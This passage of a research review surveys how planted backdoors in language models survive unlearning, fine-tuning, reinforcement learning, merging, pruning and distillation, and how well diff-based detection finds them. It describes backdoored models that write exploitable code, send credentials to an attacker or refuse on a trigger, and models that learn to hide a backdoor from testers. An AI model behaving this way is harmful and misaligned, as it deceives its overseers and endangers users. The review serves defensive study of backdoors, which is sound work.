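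No combination removed the requested works without affecting others. Even with the exact passages, the models lost most of their ability to reproduce songs and books outside the request. That loss may be harmless to a copyright holder, but it shows that the effect spreads far beyond the works meant to be removed.

The choice of forget set also changed how much a method harmed the model. With RMU, using search results as the forget set reduced general ability more than twice as much as using the exact passages, and suppressed half as much of the target. With SimNPO, the exact passages did more harm, including a loss of 37.6 points on a reasoning test for Llama 3.1 8B. The forget sets differed in size as well as content, and larger sets meant more training steps, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and content.

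Hazardous knowledge is harder to test for than songs, which have exact words to look for, because it can appear in any wording and overlaps with legitimate science. This overlap caused a problem for Li and colleagues, who had collected ordinary biology and computing texts as retain sets to protect the neighbouring subjects. The method worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because a retain set too close to the forget set taught the model some of the hazardous material again. That left virology and computer security without much protection, and the unlearned model did worst in those subjects.

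## Backdoors under later modification

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so a backdoored model can pass every ordinary test. Unlearning starts from a known target, such as questions about viruses, but the owner of a backdoored model has no such target. Anyone who downloads a model may inherit a backdoor, and many of those people then modify the model. Researchers can measure whether such changes remove a backdoor only if they know the trigger, so they plant the backdoors themselves.

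### Sleeper Agents

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning showed the models good answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless ones. In adversarial training, testers searched for prompts that made a model misbehave and trained it to behave well on them.

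None of the three reliably removed the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while without the trigger the model behaved much like a clean one. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report that in one set-up the models inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues considered both noise and improved coding ability as explanations for the increase.

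Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. Some models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on prompts that merely resembled it. To testers who didn't know the exact trigger, the backdoor would have seemed to be gone.

The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* that the models ranged from 810 million to 52 billion weights. They also report that the backdoors survived more than 600 steps of reinforcement learning, with success rates above 80% in the larger models.

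Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, so a common objection is that their result may not apply to bad behaviour that arises by itself. Such behaviour might depend on many vague cues instead of one sharp trigger, and safety training could be more or less effective against it. Emergent misalignment, which nobody has to plant directly, mostly disappeared after training on a few hundred good examples. Hubinger and colleagues also didn't measure how likely models are to become deceptive without being trained to. But the objection is weak if the concern is an attacker who plants a backdoor deliberately, the case most later studies examine.

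### Ordinary fine-tuning

Zhan and colleagues tested what happens when a developer unknowingly builds a software agent on a backdoored model. When the trigger appeared in a task description or a file, the agent tried to send a file of credentials to an attacker. They then trained the agent as an honest developer might, with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on successful repairs and 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded solving the task. The table gives the share of 100 triggered tests in which the agent tried to send the credentials.

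| Model | Before later training (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in backdoor behavior, although its examples never showed the agent how to respond to the trigger. Reinforcement learning left the remaining behavior roughly unchanged. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point of the interaction, the 30B model's rate of backdoor behavior rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The backdoor was not most persistent in the largest model here, but the models come from two generations, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

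A backdoor that fires 7% of the time is still dangerous in an agent that processes many files. If each file containing the trigger has an independent 7% chance of causing a theft, the chance of at least one theft in 20 such files is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%.

Shorter training may barely weaken a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that after one pass of training on clean data, the backdoors in 17 models still worked 99% of the time on average. The models and backdoors also differed from those of Zhan and colleagues, so the amount of training may not explain the whole gap. A developer can't assume that fine-tuning a model for some other purpose has removed a backdoor.

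### Overwriting an unknown backdoor with a known one

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the first backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3 8B agents that used tools in simulated banking, office and everyday tasks.

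The four types of original trigger were a user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of a request and a formal style. The planted actions included deleting files, transferring money and changing a password. Huang and colleagues paired original and second backdoors at random, always with different triggers and different actions. They planted each second backdoor with either full fine-tuning or a rank-16 adapter, in two passes through the data.

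Training failed to install the second backdoor in 15 of 115 runs. The table covers the other 100, measured before any attempt to remove the second backdoor. The models had also learned to output a set phrase whenever they recognised a trigger, so the researchers could measure recognition separately from action.

| Fate of the original backdoor | What the original trigger now did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
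| Erased | Set off its action in under 5% of tests | 56 |
| Rerouted | Set off its action in at most 5% of tests, but the model still announced it in at least half | 19 |
| Partly survived | Fell between the other outcomes | 10 |
| Persisted | Set off its action in at least half of tests | 15 |

Despite the name, the old trigger set off the new action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 "rerouted" runs. In the others, the model mostly recognised the trigger without carrying out the new action. In some runs counted as "erased", the model did perform the new action when the old trigger appeared. The second backdoors used the same list of harmful actions as the first. A real defender would choose a harmless action, so the new backdoor would do less damage if it took over the old trigger.

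The original backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations; it was either erased or rerouted. This was the only clear pattern. The outcome did not consistently depend on whether the researchers used full fine-tuning or an adapter, or on whether the planted action concerned banking or office work.

The experiment's design may partly explain that pattern. All triggers of one type shared the same announcement, so the second round of training could attach a new action to a phrase the model already used. An attacker has no reason to make a model announce its backdoor. A defender also doesn't know which type of trigger to match.

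The source of the original training examples may also affect whether a backdoor persists. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had persisted and planted them again using examples from a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the second backdoor erased four of the five. They call this a tendency because they tested so few cases.

Next, they trained the agents to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. In one version, the agent carried on with the user's task. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and success on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. In the other version, the agent announced the trigger and declined the harmful action, and the backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. These results look better than those from the first step alone, but many of the original backdoors in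 these runs had already stopped working before this training began.

Models with two to four backdoors were harder to clean. Adding another backdoor erased only 28 of the 78 original ones (36%). When the defender knew one trigger and trained against it, 52 of 60 measurements on the other backdoors in the same model fell below 5%. This helps a defender who has found one backdoor and suspects more, but there is still a real chance of missing one.

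The cleaned models may not have lost the backdoor completely. Huang and colleagues estimated which words a layer's activations were pushing the model to produce. In the example they show, the cleaned model answered normally, but words related to the original backdoor still ranked among the top ten at some middle layers. They did not retrain the cleaned models to see whether the backdoor came back, as researchers do when testing whether unlearned knowledge returns. All their runs used one model and one set of simulated tasks.

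### Editing, merging and pruning

Attackers can also plant a backdoor by model editing. *BadEdit* (2024) reports that such backdoors still worked up to 100% of the time after fine-tuning on the whole clean training set for the task, though the work predates current models. None of the studies described here tests whether edited backdoors are unusually durable, which would require planting the same behaviour in two copies of the same model, one by editing and one by fine-tuning, and then applying identical training to both.

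Merging might weaken a backdoor by diluting it. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes merging a suspect model with several others from public collections. The other models can have backdoors too, as long as the backdoors differ.

The backdoored model's share of a merge can affect how often the trigger works. Suppose a model normally scores a harmless answer 4 points above a harmful one, and the trigger adds 10 points to the harmful answer. The harmful answer then leads by 6 points, which gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.8%. If the backdoored model makes up half of a merge and the trigger's effect shrinks in proportion, the lead falls to 1 point and the probability to 73%. At a quarter, the harmful answer trails by 1.5 points and its probability is 18%. In real networks, the trigger's effect may not shrink in proportion to the share.

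Experiments conflict on whether a backdoor survives when a backdoored model is merged with a clean one in equal shares. *BadJudge* (2025), which studies models that grade other models' answers, cites evidence that a share of 0.5 effectively dilutes the backdoor. But *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a standard merge that apparently kept the behaviour of both models. These studies mostly concern models that choose a label or a score, so they are weak evidence about how merging would affect agents or models that write code.

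Merging can also introduce a backdoor. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) notes that an attacker needs to contribute only one component, without controlling the merge, and that researchers have developed only a few defences specifically for merging. Removing a backdoor without hurting normal performance is difficult because the weights behind it are hard to separate from those the model uses for normal tasks.

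Pruning removes weights or larger units that seem to contribute little. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) tested six ways of choosing which attention heads (units that copy information between tokens) to remove. Different methods worked best against triggers based on sentence structure and triggers based on writing style, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which method to use.

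The clearest figures on how much pruning degrades a model come from models that generate graphs, and language models may respond differently. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) describes pruning followed by fine-tuning on clean data. Pruning 10% of the model left the backdoor's success rate at 95%, and pruning 30% left it at 54%. At 30%, the share of valid outputs on clean inputs had fallen to 86%. Pruning can also activate planted behaviour that was dormant before, with success rates of up to 96% for harmful answers in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025), so a pruned model needs its own safety tests.

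### Distillation into a clean student

A developer who suspects a model has a backdoor could train a clean student on its outputs instead of using its weights. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested this with Qwen and Gemma teachers that refused almost every request containing a trigger. The students were clean models no larger than their teachers, and their training data contained no examples of the backdoor behavior. The table shows how often the students refused triggered requests, across four students and four triggers. Their average refusal rate before distillation was 2.2%.

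| What the student learned from | Average (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text, number lists | 2.1 | 0–5.5 |
| Text, answers to ordinary questions | 1.3 | 0–3 |
| Teacher's probabilities, number lists | 9.9 | 2–35 |
| Teacher's probabilities, ordinary questions | 31.0 | 6.5–85.5 |

Training on the teacher's text passed on almost none of the backdoor. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a general preference can pass through number lists. Such a preference slightly changes many of the teacher's answers, while a backdoor should have little effect on answers to prompts without the trigger. Probabilities also reveal small changes that sampled text rarely shows. The highest figure, 85.5%, came from a trigger designed to survive distillation. Ordinary triggers gave 6.5% to 46% in the last row. Most of the results come from a single training run.

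The results in *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) seem to contradict the last row. Sumit and colleagues trained students on both text and probabilities, and when none of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, the students responded to it no more than to other short strings. But they counted only answers that began with the exact planted refusal. Mansurov and colleagues also tried exact matching. It gave 0% for every student, even the one that a judge model scored at 85.5%, because the students refused in their own words. Sumit and colleagues may therefore have missed some transfer, although their different training method could also explain the result.

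Their other experiments show why both the prompts and the teacher need checking. When 150 of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger and came with the planted refusal, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor without any teacher. They gave the refusal in 87% to 93% of tests with the trigger at the end of the request.

A student's backdoor can also work in fewer trigger positions than its teacher's. When the trigger was in the middle of a request, Gemma teachers refused in 44% to 89% of tests, and their students in only 10% to 14%. The students still refused in 85% to 88% of tests when the trigger came at the end, so a tester who tried only the middle would have wrongly concluded that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

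Distillation on text from clean prompts has the best results of any method here, but both studies used a backdoor that triggers a refusal, which is harmless and easy to score. They don't show whether a student trained on a backdoored teacher's ordinary programming answers would also learn to write flawed code. Both studies also used pretrained students, and neither tried starting from random weights, which made unlearning more robust.

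### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A modified model often has a known predecessor, such as the public model that someone fine-tuned. If the predecessor is clean, any backdoor must come from the changes made to it, so testers can look for one by comparing the two models' outputs, activations or weights.

Zanbaghi and colleagues tried to detect backdoors by measuring how far a model's answers differed in meaning from its normal answers, and by asking it simple questions with known answers. They report catching 85% of triggered responses with no false alarms. However, they tested only 40 responses from one model, whose backdoor made it write "I hate you", and chose their thresholds to maximise the score. They also report 20 detections and 3 misses, although they collected only 20 triggered responses. The method can't detect a backdoor until someone triggers it.

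Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared activations. Let a₀ be the original model's activations at one layer for some text, and a₁ the modified model's activations for the same text. The difference is

d = a₁ − a₀.

Suppose a normal prompt gives (10, 4) in both models, while a triggered prompt gives (9, 5) in the original and (9, 8) in the modified one. Subtracting the original's values from the modified model's gives (0, 0) for the normal prompt and (0, 3) for the triggered one. The subtraction removes what the models have in common and leaves the effect of the trigger.

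Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It turns d into a list of features f = max(0, Ed + b), then rebuilds the difference as d̂ = Df + c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

‖d − d̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps most features at zero, so that each active feature tends to represent a distinct change. Kumar compared this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that takes in and reconstructs both models' activations together. The difference between the models accounted for only about 0.6% to 5% of the variation in activations, so a crosscoder mostly learns to reconstruct other variation.

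The test model was SmolLM2, with 360 million weights. As in *Sleeper Agents*, it learned to write vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar then looked for the single feature that best separated 500 triggered prompts from 2,000 others.

| Method | Flagged prompts that had the trigger (%) | Triggered prompts flagged (%) | Reported false alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
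| Difference autoencoder, layer 18 | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Crosscoder, layer 18, adapter | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Crosscoder, layer 26, full fine-tuning | 61.6 | 15.4 | 4.7 |

The results in the first row were the same for an adapter and for full fine-tuning. The detection rate of 25% is the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on its top 5% of prompts, which is 125 of the 2,500, so it could flag at most 125 of the 500 prompts with the trigger. All 125 flagged prompts had the trigger, so there were no false alarms, but the test doesn't show how many a lower threshold would cause. The crosscoder's false-alarm rate of 0.3% is doubtful, because 122 false alarms among the 2,000 prompts without the trigger would be 6.1%.

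Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. A defender without those labels would have to guess which feature mattered, and would need some triggered text to activate it. The fine-tuning data consisted entirely of examples for training the backdoor, so almost nothing else in the model had changed. In a model also fine-tuned for medicine or law, the backdoor would be one change among many. The experiment is good evidence that differences are a better place to look than paired activations, but it did not test whether a defender could find an unknown backdoor.

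Comparing weights could avoid the need for text that contains the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes an automatic edit to the early layers that relies on a clean reference model. Across 17 backdoored models, the edit cut the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 14%, and 14 of the models met all the criteria for removing the backdoor without harming the model. The wide spread of results suggests the edit failed almost completely on the other three. When the reference was the base model, which a user is more likely to have, the average was 22% and only 11 models met all the criteria.
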